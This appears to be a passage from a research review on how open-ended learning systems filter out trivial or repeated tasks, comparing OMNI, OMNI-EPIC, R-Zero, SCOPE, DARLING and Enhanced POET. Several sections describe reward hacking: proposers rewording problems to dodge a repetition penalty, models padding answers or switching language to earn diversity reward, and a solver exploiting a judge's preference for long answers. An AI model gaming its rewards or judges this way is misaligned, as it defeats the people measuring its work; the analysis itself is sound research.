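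The compound tasks in Crafter are similar. They increase the number of pointless tasks from 90 to 195, or 93% of the achievable ones. If the language model recognises them all and learning progress is equal across tasks, the 0.001 weight cuts their share of the total sampling weight to 1.3%.

### Why embeddings struggle with compounds

Comparing sentence embeddings takes less compute than querying a language model. When Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to decide which tasks were boring, the agents did as well on repeat tasks as they did with the language model, but worse on compound tasks.

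A simplified embedding suggests why. Give each word its own direction in space and represent a task as the sum of its words. The cosine similarity of two tasks is then 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have no words in common. These are the similarities for three new tasks:

| New task | Closest familiar task | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Collect 5 wood" | "Collect wood" | 0.82 |
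| "Collect coal, place table" | "Collect coal" | 0.71 |
| "Make stone pickaxe" | "Make wood pickaxe" | 0.67 |

The stone pickaxe is a real step forward, but the other two tasks are trivial if the agent has already mastered their parts. A cut-off of 0.75 catches the repeated task but misses the compound one. Catching both without rejecting the pickaxe would require a cut-off between 0.67 and 0.71, and with real embeddings that range may be even narrower.

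Another problem, which a better cut-off can't solve, is that similarity doesn't depend on what the agent can already do. "Collect coal, place table" is equally similar to "collect coal" whether or not the agent can place a table. If it can't, the second half of the task is new. A language model can identify the two instructions and take into account whether the agent can already do both.

### Synonyms and what the agent already knows

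The experiment with synonyms shows how the language model can be wrong about the agent. The model treated "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already collect wood, as an English speaker would. But the agent had started with no knowledge of English and didn't know what "gather" meant.

The mistake hurt learning because the agent practised the unfamiliar words very little. Zhang and colleagues corrected the prompt so that the language model no longer treated the synonyms as familiar to the agent. The average number of tasks learned rose 28%, from 307 to 393.

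Whether a synonym is trivial therefore depends on the agent, including how it receives its instructions. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, the agent receives each goal as an embedding from a pretrained language model, which should place "gather wood" close to "collect wood" from the start. The synonym would probably be trivial for that agent, whereas the agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had something small but real to learn from it.

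So asking a model what people find interesting isn't enough. As Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, people and artificial learners differ in what helps them make progress. A prompt can describe some of these differences, but only those its author has noticed. In this experiment, the researchers found the problem and rewrote the prompt themselves.

### What the experiments can prove

The main difficulty with the Crafter results is that Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were boring and also gave GPT-3 that rule in the prompt, through worked examples in which repeats of a familiar task were boring. GPT-3 then applied the rule to a list where 90 of the 105 achievable tasks were repeats. This tests whether GPT-3 can generalise from examples, which is much easier than discovering what is worth learning.

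A very simple program could also sort the repeats by deleting the number from "collect 5 wood" and checking whether the agent could already do what was left. The success of embeddings on this list also suggests that sorting it doesn't require much judgment. Compounds are a harder test because the filter has to recognise that a task with new wording only combines familiar ones.

The total number of tasks learned is better evidence than the number of interesting ones, because it counts every achievable task equally, whatever its label. OMNI's agents learned 82 tasks, while those trained with learning progress alone learned 55. This difference shows that the filter improved training in this game, but not that the model would recognise trivial variation that its prompt doesn't describe.

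AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, is a less restricted test because its tasks don't come from a short fixed list. Agents learned no tasks with uniform sampling, 2 with learning progress and 13 with OMNI. But OMNI also had a better way of generating tasks, so the 11 more tasks it learned than learning progress may have come from better proposals, from filtering or from both. A fairer test of the filter would give all three methods the same set of generated tasks.

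The experiments date from 2023 and used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now far behind the best models. A current model would probably recognize without examples that collecting eight pieces of wood is much like collecting seven. The mistake about synonyms, however, was about the agent, not English. A better model might avoid it if the prompt explained how the agent was built, but it couldn't infer this from the task names alone.

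### A replication, and a simpler method that did better

Sullivan and colleagues reimplemented OMNI and learning progress and ran them with Zhang and colleagues' original training code. Success rates matched those of the original versions throughout training. This is good evidence that the method works as described, but weaker evidence that the results apply more widely, because the agent, the game and the tasks were the same and each run lasted only 10 million steps.

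They then tried choosing tasks by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, and this worked significantly better in Crafter than choosing them by learning progress. Adding OMNI's filter didn't improve either of the two versions they tested, one that samples from all tasks according to $p(1-p)$ and one that concentrates on the tasks with the highest values of $p(1-p)$.

This may be because the filter was correcting a weakness in the learning-progress score, which strongly favours changes at low success rates and so gives new variants an advantage. The alternative doesn't have this bias, since it gives tasks with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 the same score of 0.09.

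The filter could even remove tasks that $p(1-p)$ correctly ranks highly. Suppose an agent succeeds at "collect stone" 90% of the time and at "collect 3 stone" 50% of the time. The scores are 0.09 and 0.25, so the harder task ranks higher. OMNI treats "collect stone" as interesting and probably classes "collect 3 stone" as boring, which cuts the harder task's score to 0.00025. The agent then practises the task it can nearly always do, although collecting three stones might have been better practice because it demands more of the same skill.

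This result shows that a filter's benefit depends on the score it corrects, so OMNI's improvement over learning progress doesn't prove that every system needs a language model. It doesn't make $p(1-p)$ a general remedy for trivial variation, because $p(1-p)$ still gives every half-learned variant a high score, and its advantage here comes from one game and fairly short runs.

Sullivan and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing tasks in three more environments, but could use OMNI only in Crafter. The tasks in the other environments were numbered levels or maps, with no descriptions a language model could use to judge whether they contained a new challenge.

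### Asking what a task leads to

OMNI asks a language model whether a task is boring given what the agent can do. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* instead asks which other tasks training on it would help with. The paper objects that methods like OMNI judge tasks individually and don't model how training on one affects learning on others.

Before training, a language model reads descriptions of the tasks and the agent and estimates a strength $C(s,t)$ between 0 and 1 for useful connections from one task, $s$, to another, $t$. A strong connection means that learning $s$ should improve performance on $t$ or make later practice on $t$ more effective. The system then calculates each task's downstream potential:

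$$D_i(m)=\sum_{t\neq m}w(t)\max_{p}\left[\kappa^{|p|}\prod_{(s,u)\in p}C_i(s,u)\right].$$

Here $w(t)$ is the importance of task $t$, and $p$ is a path of connections from $m$ to $t$, up to a maximum length. $|p|$ is the number of steps in the path, and $\kappa$ reduces the value of longer paths. The system takes the strongest path to each task. $C_i$ is $C$ with connections to tasks the agent has already learned set to zero.

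Suppose the only goal that matters is to have 64 pieces of wood, so $w=1$ for that goal and 0 for all others. If the connections from 16 to 32 and from 32 to 64 both have strength 0.8, and $\kappa=0.9$, then the goal of having 32 pieces has a downstream potential of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. The goal of having 16 pieces has a potential of $0.72^2\approx0.52$, ignoring any direct connection from 16 to 64. Progress on either goal is therefore valuable, even though neither matters in itself.

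The system combines this with learning progress:

$$S_i(m)=h(\widehat{LP}_i(m))\left[\tilde w_i(m)+\alpha\tilde D_i(m)\right].$$

The function $h$ turns recent progress into a positive weight, and $\alpha$ sets how much downstream benefits count. The tildes mean that the system has put importance and downstream potential on comparable scales.

A second set of estimates covers tasks the agent has never completed. For each task, the language model names a few others the agent should be able to do first. As the agent gets better at those, the system gives it more practice on the unlearned task, even though its learning progress on that task is still zero. This could help an agent that is nearly ready to learn to peel an egg.

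The experiments used Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. In the first set, only one target mattered at a time, but the agent could also train on the other 255 goals. These were the success rates on three of the four targets after about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five runs:

| Target | Learning progress | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
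| Have at least 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the estimates sped up learning, but both methods reached similar success rates. Training only on the target gave a final success rate of zero in every case.

The learning-progress method was at a disadvantage here because all the importance was on one target. It had no basis for ranking the other goals, so it chose equally among them. The language model's estimates at least gave the system some guidance on where to look. Randomly swapping the goals in the model's map of connections removed only some of the benefit. In the successful runs on the dungeon and the furnace, the swapped map still happened to assign substantial value to a real prerequisite.

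The wood target shows that changing a number in a task isn't always trivial. In the best run, while the agent still couldn't collect 64 pieces, the system gave it a lot of training on smaller amounts, such as 32. As the agent became reliable at those amounts, the system shifted towards 64. A filter that rejected "collect 32 wood" as a repeat would have removed a useful intermediate task.

But having 64 pieces of wood was worthwhile only because the researchers had made it the target. If all 256 goals matter equally, a goal's downstream potential depends on what else is on the list. If the list includes many amounts of wood, each could seem valuable because it leads to the next. The language model can estimate which skills build on others, but the researchers still have to supply $w$, which specifies what the skills are for.

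When every goal counted equally, the estimates helped much less. The ordinary agent learned slightly faster at first but ended up at about the same level as with learning progress alone. The benefit was larger for an agent that could use its behaviour for one goal while pursuing another. With the estimates, that agent averaged 31.3% success across all goals, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone, and succeeded at least sometimes on 41.3% of them, compared with 31.6%. Knowing how tasks build on one another seems to be more useful to an agent that can directly reuse what it has learned.

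### Giving the model more to look at

A success rate gives a language model very little information about how an agent behaves, so *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) uses video as well. After each stage of training, a model that can process video receives footage of the agents playing, their win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next task. A simple text comparison matches its answer to a valid task on the list.

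They tested this on team battles in the game StarCraft. In one case, the agents had a 0% win rate, which didn't show whether they were improving. The video showed that they had gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing to a single remaining enemy. The model recommended more practice on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. The method trained agents more effectively than a version without video or methods that used numerical scores.

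Video could also help a model identify trivial variants. If an agent uses the same movements to place a fork in two positions, the model might classify the second task as adding nothing. The StarCraft experiments don't test this. Their tasks differ in the number and type of units, and even a task that differs only in number may not be trivial, because a larger army may require new tactics.

*SENSEI* (2025) uses images to judge situations instead of tasks. A model compares pairs of images from earlier play and picks the more interesting one, and the system turns these choices into a reward. The agent learns to reach interesting situations and then explore what it is still uncertain about. This provides guidance without a list of tasks, but the comparisons don't reveal whether the agent has already mastered what the images show, whereas OMNI's question takes account of what the agent does well.

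All these methods assume that a model's preferences are a good guide to what an agent should learn. In Molinaro and colleagues' potion game, however, three of the five models chose easy potions more often than people did. Most also favoured the first potion on the list, although its position had nothing to do with what they could learn from it. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act like human participants helped only to a limited extent.

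OMNI uses the model differently, to sort tasks, while learning progress helps decide which one comes next. A preference for easy tasks may therefore matter less, but the order of the list could still affect which tasks the model labels boring. Researchers could check this by shuffling the list and prompting the model again.

OMNI's sorting loop also requires a task list short enough to test the agent on every task and show the remaining ones to the model. This is impossible with an endless supply of tasks, so Faldor and colleagues compare each newly generated task only with the most similar ones in an archive.

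## Rejecting near-duplicates when tasks are generated

Faldor and colleagues built OMNI-EPIC, which writes each task as a program, so in principle it could create any task a computer can simulate. They warn that a search through so many possibilities could endlessly produce trivial, redundant or overcomplicated tasks.

Down-weighting is not enough when the supply of variants is endless. OMNI-EPIC instead discards a trivial variant before any agent trains on it. The check takes far less computation than training, and it keeps the variant out of the archive. That matters because the system starts each proposal from a random archived task. If 40 of the 50 archived tasks involve kicking a ball into a goal, four in five proposals will start from one of them, and each new variant added raises that share.

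### How OMNI-EPIC checks a task

The archive starts with three tasks that the researchers wrote. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the agents failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these tasks and proposes a new one in words. The prompt asks for a task that is both learnable and interesting.
3. A language model turns the proposal into Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
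4. The system retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the new one. A second model of interestingness compares them and judges whether the new task is interestingly different. If it isn't, the system discards the task and starts again.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on the most similar task it mastered.
6. A separate piece of code tests whether the agent has succeeded. If it hasn't, a language model revises the task, for example by simplifying the world, up to a set number of times.
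7. The task goes into the archive as learned or failed.

Step 1 retrieves similar tasks so that new tasks can build on old ones. In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then proposed a bridge with both. This combines tasks better than "collect wood, then collect stone" does, because the agent has to deal with both difficulties at once. But a model that has just read several similar tasks may write another of the same kind, which is one reason to have step 4.

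Faldor and colleagues give two other reasons. The proposer receives only a small part of the archive, so it may repeat a task from the rest. They also think judging a proposal is often easier for a language model than writing a good one. They compare the process to research, in which a scientist gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see if it is new.

### What the OMNI-EPIC experiments measured

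Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 rounds without training any agents, assuming that an agent could learn every task. The tasks ranged from kicking balls into goals to avoiding moving obstacles, delivering objects and crossing platforms. Several were similar: the robot had to fetch something and bring it back, but in different surroundings, with one object or several, or with a limit of three minutes or five. Faldor and colleagues say that such variety could make agents more robust. That is plausible for a new building, but a longer time limit alone would add almost nothing. Since no agent trained on these tasks, we can't tell from this run which changes required new skills.

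They then did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second model rejected only 1 as uninteresting. The proposer may have avoided most trivial variants by itself, or the second model may have been lenient.

An ablation experiment compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions, each missing one part, to see what that part contributes. One version had no archive. The other had no model of interestingness, so its prompt didn't ask for interesting tasks and it skipped the second check. Because both changes were made together, the comparison can't show how much the second check adds beyond the effect of the prompt.

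The first measure was task diversity. Faldor and colleagues embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. Over three repeats of each version, again without training, the full system filled significantly more cells than the other versions (p < 0.05). The statistical evidence is thin, because there are only 20 ways to rank three runs against three. An exact version of their test therefore can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if the full system wins every comparison. The reported value must depend on an approximation or on pooled data. Filled cells are also a weak measure of worth, as AutoQD's sliding robots showed.

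The second measure, ANNECS-OMNI, used five repeats with training. It extends ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, which counts a task if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent and the system eventually solves it. A trivial variant such as "collect 7 wood" could meet both conditions, so Faldor and colleagues added a third, that a language model rates the task as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions, and its score kept rising throughout the runs.

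But ANNECS-OMNI isn't independent of the filter, because both use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Suppose the model rates a task as interesting only if it has moving platforms, as 40% of proposals do. With the filter, an agent trains only on tasks with moving platforms, and if it learns 20 of them, it scores 20. If it learns 20 tasks without the filter, only about 8 have moving platforms and count toward the score. The score is about 2.5 times higher with the filter, even though the tasks are no more useful.

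People's ratings of how interesting the tasks are would be a more independent check, but Faldor and colleagues asked their 50 participants only whether agents had completed the tasks. The participants agreed with the automatic test 72.7% of the time. Another check would be whether learning the accepted tasks helps an agent with other tasks. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task, and Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that these agents generalise.

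### Thresholds and archives

The simplest filter for near-duplicates rejects anything whose embedding is too close to an earlier one. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) applies this to programs instead of tasks. The system uses language models to improve a program that solves a fixed problem. It compares each new version's embedding with those of the others in the same population, and if the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model checks whether the program is meaningfully different.

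Lange and colleagues tested the filter on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting programs based only on the similarity of their embeddings improved the search substantially. Adding the language model's judgment helped only marginally, so they concluded that embeddings are a good stand-in for novelty.

This conclusion may not carry over to systems that invent tasks. ShinkaEvolve has an outside measure of success, the sum of the radii, so a near-duplicate that passes the filter wastes an evaluation but doesn't change what counts as progress. OMNI-EPIC has no such measure, and an agent trains on whatever the filter accepts, with the result going into the archive.

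Passing the filter doesn't guarantee a new idea either. Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to improve programs for ten programming contests. It raised the programs' scores by about 2.3% on average, but the new versions stayed close to the original algorithms.

A similarity threshold limits how similar any two tasks can be but still allows a huge number of them. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Even in three dimensions, at least 40 directions can all be that far apart. The number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions.

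The right threshold also depends on what the embeddings represent. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, merge software tests whose similarity exceeds 0.9. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, chose 0.8 for research proposals. They had a language model write 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 5% remained after they removed duplicates. That model is now well out of date, but newer measurements of generated maths questions, described below, also show heavy repetition.

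Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, combine embeddings with a judge, much as OMNI-EPIC does. Their system, AC/DC, develops a population of language models together with the tasks used to test them. It makes new models by merging existing ones, and new tasks as follows:

1. A large language model sees an existing task and three random others. Depending on how many of the current models solve the existing task, it writes a harder task, an easier one or a new variant.
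2. The system retrieves the three most similar tasks from the full archive, and a judge decides whether the proposal is different enough.
3. The large model tries to solve its own task and corrects errors in the question or the scoring code.
4. If none of the models in the population can solve the task, the system puts the original task back.

The second step rejects duplicates, and the fourth removes tasks that are impossible for the current models. Comparing a proposal with only three neighbours takes little compute, but it can fail to reject a task that only combines skills from distant parts of the archive.

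Dai and colleagues evaluated AC/DC on outside benchmarks, which avoids the circularity of ANNECS-OMNI. They counted a question as solved if at least one model in a selected group answered it correctly. Groups of eight solved about 3% more than GPT-4o on average, but GPT-4o had only one attempt. The average advantage was about 2% over a single general model that also got eight attempts, which is a fairer comparison. These results measure the whole system, including the merging of models, so they don't show how much the novelty check contributes.

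### When a reworded problem passes as new

The problem is harder in self-play systems because they train the proposer as well as the solver. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts both from the same language model and uses no human-written training problems. It rewards the proposer for maths questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and subtracts a penalty from that reward to discourage repetition.

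*Learning What to Practice* (2026) sets out how the penalty works. The system compares every pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. The distance between questions $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$d_{ij}=1-\mathrm{BLEU}(x_i,x_j).$$

The system then groups nearby questions into clusters. If a batch contains $B$ questions, each question in cluster $C_k$ gets a penalty of

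$$r_{\text{rep}}=\frac{|C_k|}{B},$$

where $|C_k|$ is the number of questions in the cluster. A question like no other in a batch of 100 therefore loses 0.01, while one in a cluster of 44 loses 0.44.

BLEU compares wording, so the penalty can misjudge whether two problems are the same. It would treat "Find the sum of the first 20 odd numbers" and "Add up 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 39" as different because they have no word sequences in common, although they are the same problem. Changing "odd" to "prime" in the first question makes a different problem, but the penalty would probably treat the two as similar because their wording is nearly the same.

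Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured how much repetition gets past this penalty. They randomly sampled 200 of the questions R-Zero selected for training in its fifth round and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to group those with the same mathematical structure. The three largest groups made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero's clustering had split the largest group into 22 clusters.

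This splitting removes most of the penalty. Suppose a batch of 100 questions contains 44 versions of one problem. Each version loses 0.44 if they all fall in a single cluster, but only 0.02 if they are spread evenly over 22 clusters. The proposer can learn to exploit this without understanding BLEU, because training makes whatever earns more reward more likely, and rewording an old problem earns more than repeating it word for word.

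Changing the numbers or the setting can produce the same illusion in practical tasks. The Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, describe building training tasks for Occamy-1.0, a language model that does office work with files and software. They found that tasks made from one template can look varied while posing essentially the same problem. They distinguish three kinds of change:

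- Presentation changes alter names, dates or language but not what the agent has to do.
- Realisation changes keep the required skills but alter the files, tools or constraints.
- Compositional changes alter how the steps depend on one another.

The team looked at four parts of a task: the files, the state of the software, the wording of the request and the grading criteria. They kept tasks on which a stronger model clearly outscored a weaker one. How often a family of tasks produced such gaps depended more on how many of the four parts really varied than on the tasks' intended difficulty. This is a practical lesson from building a dataset rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a filter should compare what an agent has to do in each task, not just the descriptions.

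### Training a proposer against its filter

Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once a system optimises it, also applies to filters. A proposer rewarded for passing a filter will find tasks that the filter wrongly accepts.

Suppose 90% of a model's proposals are trivial, and a filter catches 90% of those without ever rejecting a good task. Out of 100 proposals, 9 trivial tasks and 10 good ones pass, so 47% of the training tasks are trivial. If nobody trains the proposer, that share stays about the same. If the proposer earns reward for each task that passes, it will write more of the kinds that pass. When trivial tasks that pass the filter are easier to write than good ones, the trivial share can rise towards 100%.

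*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen with two measures of diversity. Its method, DARLING, trains a language model to give answers that are both good and different from one another. Although the method applies to answers rather than tasks, rewarding diversity raises the same difficulty in both.

For each prompt, the model writes $G$ answers. A classifier judges which of them mean the same thing and sorts them into groups, or equivalence classes. As *Creative Priming* (2026) writes it, the diversity of answer $i$ is

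$$D_i=\frac{G-|\text{partition}(i)|}{G-1},$$

where $|\text{partition}(i)|$ is the size of its group. If two of four answers make the same joke, each has a diversity of 2/3, while the other two have a diversity of 1. DARLING multiplies this number by the answer's quality. In maths, where a wrong answer has a quality of 0, an unusual mistake therefore earns nothing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a simpler measure would do by replacing the classifier with the share of four-word sequences in an answer that don't appear in any of the other answers. The table compares the two measures. The first column of results is for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the other two are for a Qwen model with 4 billion.

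| What the training rewards | Number of distinct answers | Maths problems solved in one attempt | Maths problems solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.28 | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × new word sequences | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Rewarding the model for new word sequences made it slightly worse at solving maths problems in one attempt than rewarding quality alone did. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the model often earned the diversity reward by writing in another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. A proposer rewarded for novelty could similarly pad its tasks with extra rules or irrelevant details that complicate them without making them more useful.

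The classifier was harder to exploit, but deciding what counts as a meaningful difference still takes judgment. In one example, a user wants a single suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Two of the four answers from a model trained with DARLING recommended the same brand for different reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe these as meaningfully distinct, but they are the same answer to someone who only wanted a recommendation.

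### How proposers collapse in self-play

A proposer can also learn to write tasks that suit the judge. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies self-play on open-ended tasks such as writing plans and summaries. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task from it. The solver, which doesn't see the article, searches for information and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model writes marking criteria from the article and grades the answer. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's average grade is 0.5.

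Before accepting a task, the judge also checks that the task is about the article and identifies its subject clearly enough for the solver to find it. These checks tie each task to a particular article, which gives the system an outside source of variety, but they don't test for novelty directly.

Kwan and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time. These are average scores on eight benchmarks for a model that started at 37.7:

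| Version | Score after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.1 |
| Proposer frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| Without the two checks on tasks | 37.4 |
| Without a penalty for long answers | 32.8 |

Without the checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article. It still earned a high reward because the solver got middling grades on these tasks, but the tasks became more alike and the solver ended up slightly worse than at the start. The length penalty prevented a similar problem in the solver. The judge tended to grade longer answers higher, and without the penalty the solver exploited this until training collapsed.

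Freezing the proposer stops it from learning to exploit the judge, but also from adjusting its tasks as the solver improves. By the third round, the average grade on the frozen proposer's tasks had risen to 0.71, so the tasks were becoming too easy. OMNI-EPIC partly avoids this problem by keeping its language models fixed but having the proposer read an archive that grows as agents learn. Its tasks can then change without training the proposer on a judge's scores.

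In R-Zero, the decline comes later. Li, Huang and colleagues ran it for ten rounds, starting from a model that averaged 46.17% on seven maths benchmarks. The average peaked at 49.10% in the third round and fell to 34.60% by the tenth.

Repetition is only part of the reason. The share of valid questions also fell, from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, by GPT-5.6 Sol's assessment. The invalid questions had missing conditions, contradictions or unclear definitions. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly disagree, and answers to nonsensical questions also tend to disagree. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid.

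Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm a solver by training one on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The first scored 46.54% and the second 49.91%. Invalid questions therefore explain some of the decline, and a filter for near-duplicates would not have removed them.

Li, Huang and colleagues propose *R-Quest*, which deals with both problems. It first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions. To catch repetition, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch. Two questions count as the same type if they have essentially the same mathematical setup and ask for the same kind of result, even if their wording or numbers differ. Belonging to the same branch of maths is not enough. If any of the eight matches, the proposer's reward for that question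 drops to zero.

If a share $p$ of the other questions is of the same type, the chance of passing is about

$$(1-p)^8.$$

| Share of the batch of the same type | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |

This discourages a proposer from relying on a few types of question, but not from reusing a larger fixed set. A proposer could divide every batch equally among the same 100 types and still pass 92% of the time.

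Li, He and colleagues point out that a system that checks for repetition only within each batch can return to old types of question in later rounds. Their method, R-Diverse, therefore keeps a permanent memory of earlier questions and penalises new ones that are too similar. It compares the reasoning skills that questions require instead of their wording.

Over five rounds, the best average score was 49.10% for R-Zero, 49.82% for R-Diverse and 51.64% for R-Quest. After ten rounds, R-Quest reached 51.92%, more than 17 points above R-Zero. Because the benchmarks don't depend on the novelty judge's ratings, this is good evidence that a system can train a proposer against a frozen judge for ten rounds without collapse. But R-Quest also rejects invalid questions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the novelty check.

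Tasks with checkable answers reduce some of these risks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both writes coding tasks and solves them, and the system runs code to verify them, so the proposer can't rely on a judge's vague idea of a correct answer. Running the code doesn't by itself show whether a task is new, since an old program with different numbers also runs.

### Updating the judge with human feedback

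One proposed response to Goodhart's law is to keep retraining the judge on human ratings. People would regularly mark the trivial tasks in a sample of those the judge had accepted, and researchers would retrain it on these ratings so that a trick that worked in one round would stop working in the next. Hughes and colleagues suggest human feedback as a practical guide to what people find interesting.

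None of these systems tests that idea. SCOPE's judge and R-Quest's novelty judge stay frozen. R-Quest's solver, which judges whether questions are valid, keeps training, but without new human ratings. DARLING's general classifier learned from human ratings, but only of whether two answers mean the same thing, and its training ended before the language model began to optimise against it. For maths, the ratings came from another language model.

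Human raters would probably catch obvious padding and rewording, but as the synonyms in Crafter showed, they would also need to know what the agent can already do. They would need to see the agent's record as well as the task, and perhaps a video of its attempts.

The quality of the judge's criteria may matter more than how often the judge is updated. In SCOPE, changing the size of the model that graded answers moved the average score by only 0.7 points. Using a smaller model to write the grading criteria lowered it by 2.8 points, because the criteria often left out specific facts and any answer on the right topic could meet them. A novelty judge could have the same weakness if its prompt only asks whether a task is "interesting". R-Quest uses a more specific test of whether two problems have the same setup and require the same kind of result, which makes it harder for a proposer to get superficial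 changes accepted.

A direct test would run the same self-play system with a frozen judge and with one that people regularly correct, then compare the resulting solvers on problems that neither judge helped select. It would also need to count the hours people spend rating, since a judge that needs constant correction would lose much of its advantage over people choosing the tasks themselves.

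## Judging novelty by how agents respond and by later use

A judge that reads a task's description can always be fooled by a task that only sounds new. Some filters use no judge and instead measure how a set of agents performs on a new task, or whether learning it helps with something else later.

### Ranking agents on a new course

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) improves the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), a system that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate agent for each course. POET periodically alters existing courses at random, discards the results that are too easy or too hard for its agents, and keeps the most novel of the rest. It also tests agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent with a copy of another that does better.

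The original POET measured novelty with features that its designers had picked, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. A wider gap therefore counted as new whether or not it called for a different way of walking. Enhanced POET describes a course by its effect on the agents:

1. Every stored agent attempts the course, including agents from retired courses.
2. The system clips each score to a fixed range. A very low score just means that the agent failed, and a very high one that it has little left to learn.
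3. It replaces the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks. The system then scores novelty as novelty search does, using the five nearest courses, current or retired.

Suppose four agents get these scores, all within the clipping range:

| Course | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
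| Narrow gap | 220 | 180 | 140 | 90 |
| Slightly wider gap | 205 | 160 | 115 | 60 |
| Stumps | 60 | 110 | 150 | 210 |

The wider gap is harder for every agent, but the order stays the same. Both gap courses have the ranks (0.5, 0.17, −0.17, −0.5), so the distance between them is zero. The stumps reverse the order, which puts them at a distance of

$$\sqrt{1^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+1^2}\approx1.49$$

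from either gap course, the largest possible with four agents. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect such reversals. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but the same gait carries it over high stumps.

The method would also reject "collect 7 wood" if the agents ranked in the same order on it as on "collect 6 wood", without needing any information about wood.

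### What Enhanced POET achieved

On the original type of course, ranking the agents produced the same variety and difficulty as using the hand-picked features, but took 82.4% more training steps. This is a fairly good result for a general method, because the designers had chosen those features for these courses. The ranking method also allowed Wang and colleagues to use terrain with no obvious list of features. In Enhanced POET, the terrain is generated by a small neural network that grows during the run and can in principle produce any landscape.

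With this terrain, the system was still creating and solving new courses after 60,000 iterations, by the ANNECS count, while the original POET levelled off after about 20,000. The two systems differ in their terrain, novelty measure and rule for transferring agents. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's stagnation to its limited terrain, so the result provides little evidence about the ranking itself.

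They also took 15 courses that Enhanced POET had solved, from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, and tried to solve them both by training an agent directly on the course and by starting it on flat ground and gradually raising the obstacles. With as much computation as POET had used, both approaches worked on early courses but did much worse than POET on late ones. Training on a varied set of courses therefore seems to have helped the agents solve the late ones.

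A full run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Every stored agent has to attempt a candidate course before it can be judged, so 1,000 agents make 1,000 attempts. That adds little computation here, because a single training step already tries 512 variations of an agent. But new agents also have to attempt the old courses to keep the rankings comparable, and 1,000 agents on 1,000 courses make a million attempts. POET already makes some of these attempts when it looks for transfers. The method would be much less practical if each attempt took an hour.

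### When rankings mislead

The method needs agents with different strengths, because if the agents rank in the same order on every course, no course looks new. Enhanced POET's agents were suitable because they were specialists, and they often failed even on courses older than their own. OMNI trains one agent for all tasks. It could store earlier versions of that agent, but later versions would probably beat earlier ones on most tasks, so the ranking would mostly reflect their age.

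The method also misses any obstacle that defeats every agent, because all the scores then fall to the lower limit, as they do on any other impossible course.

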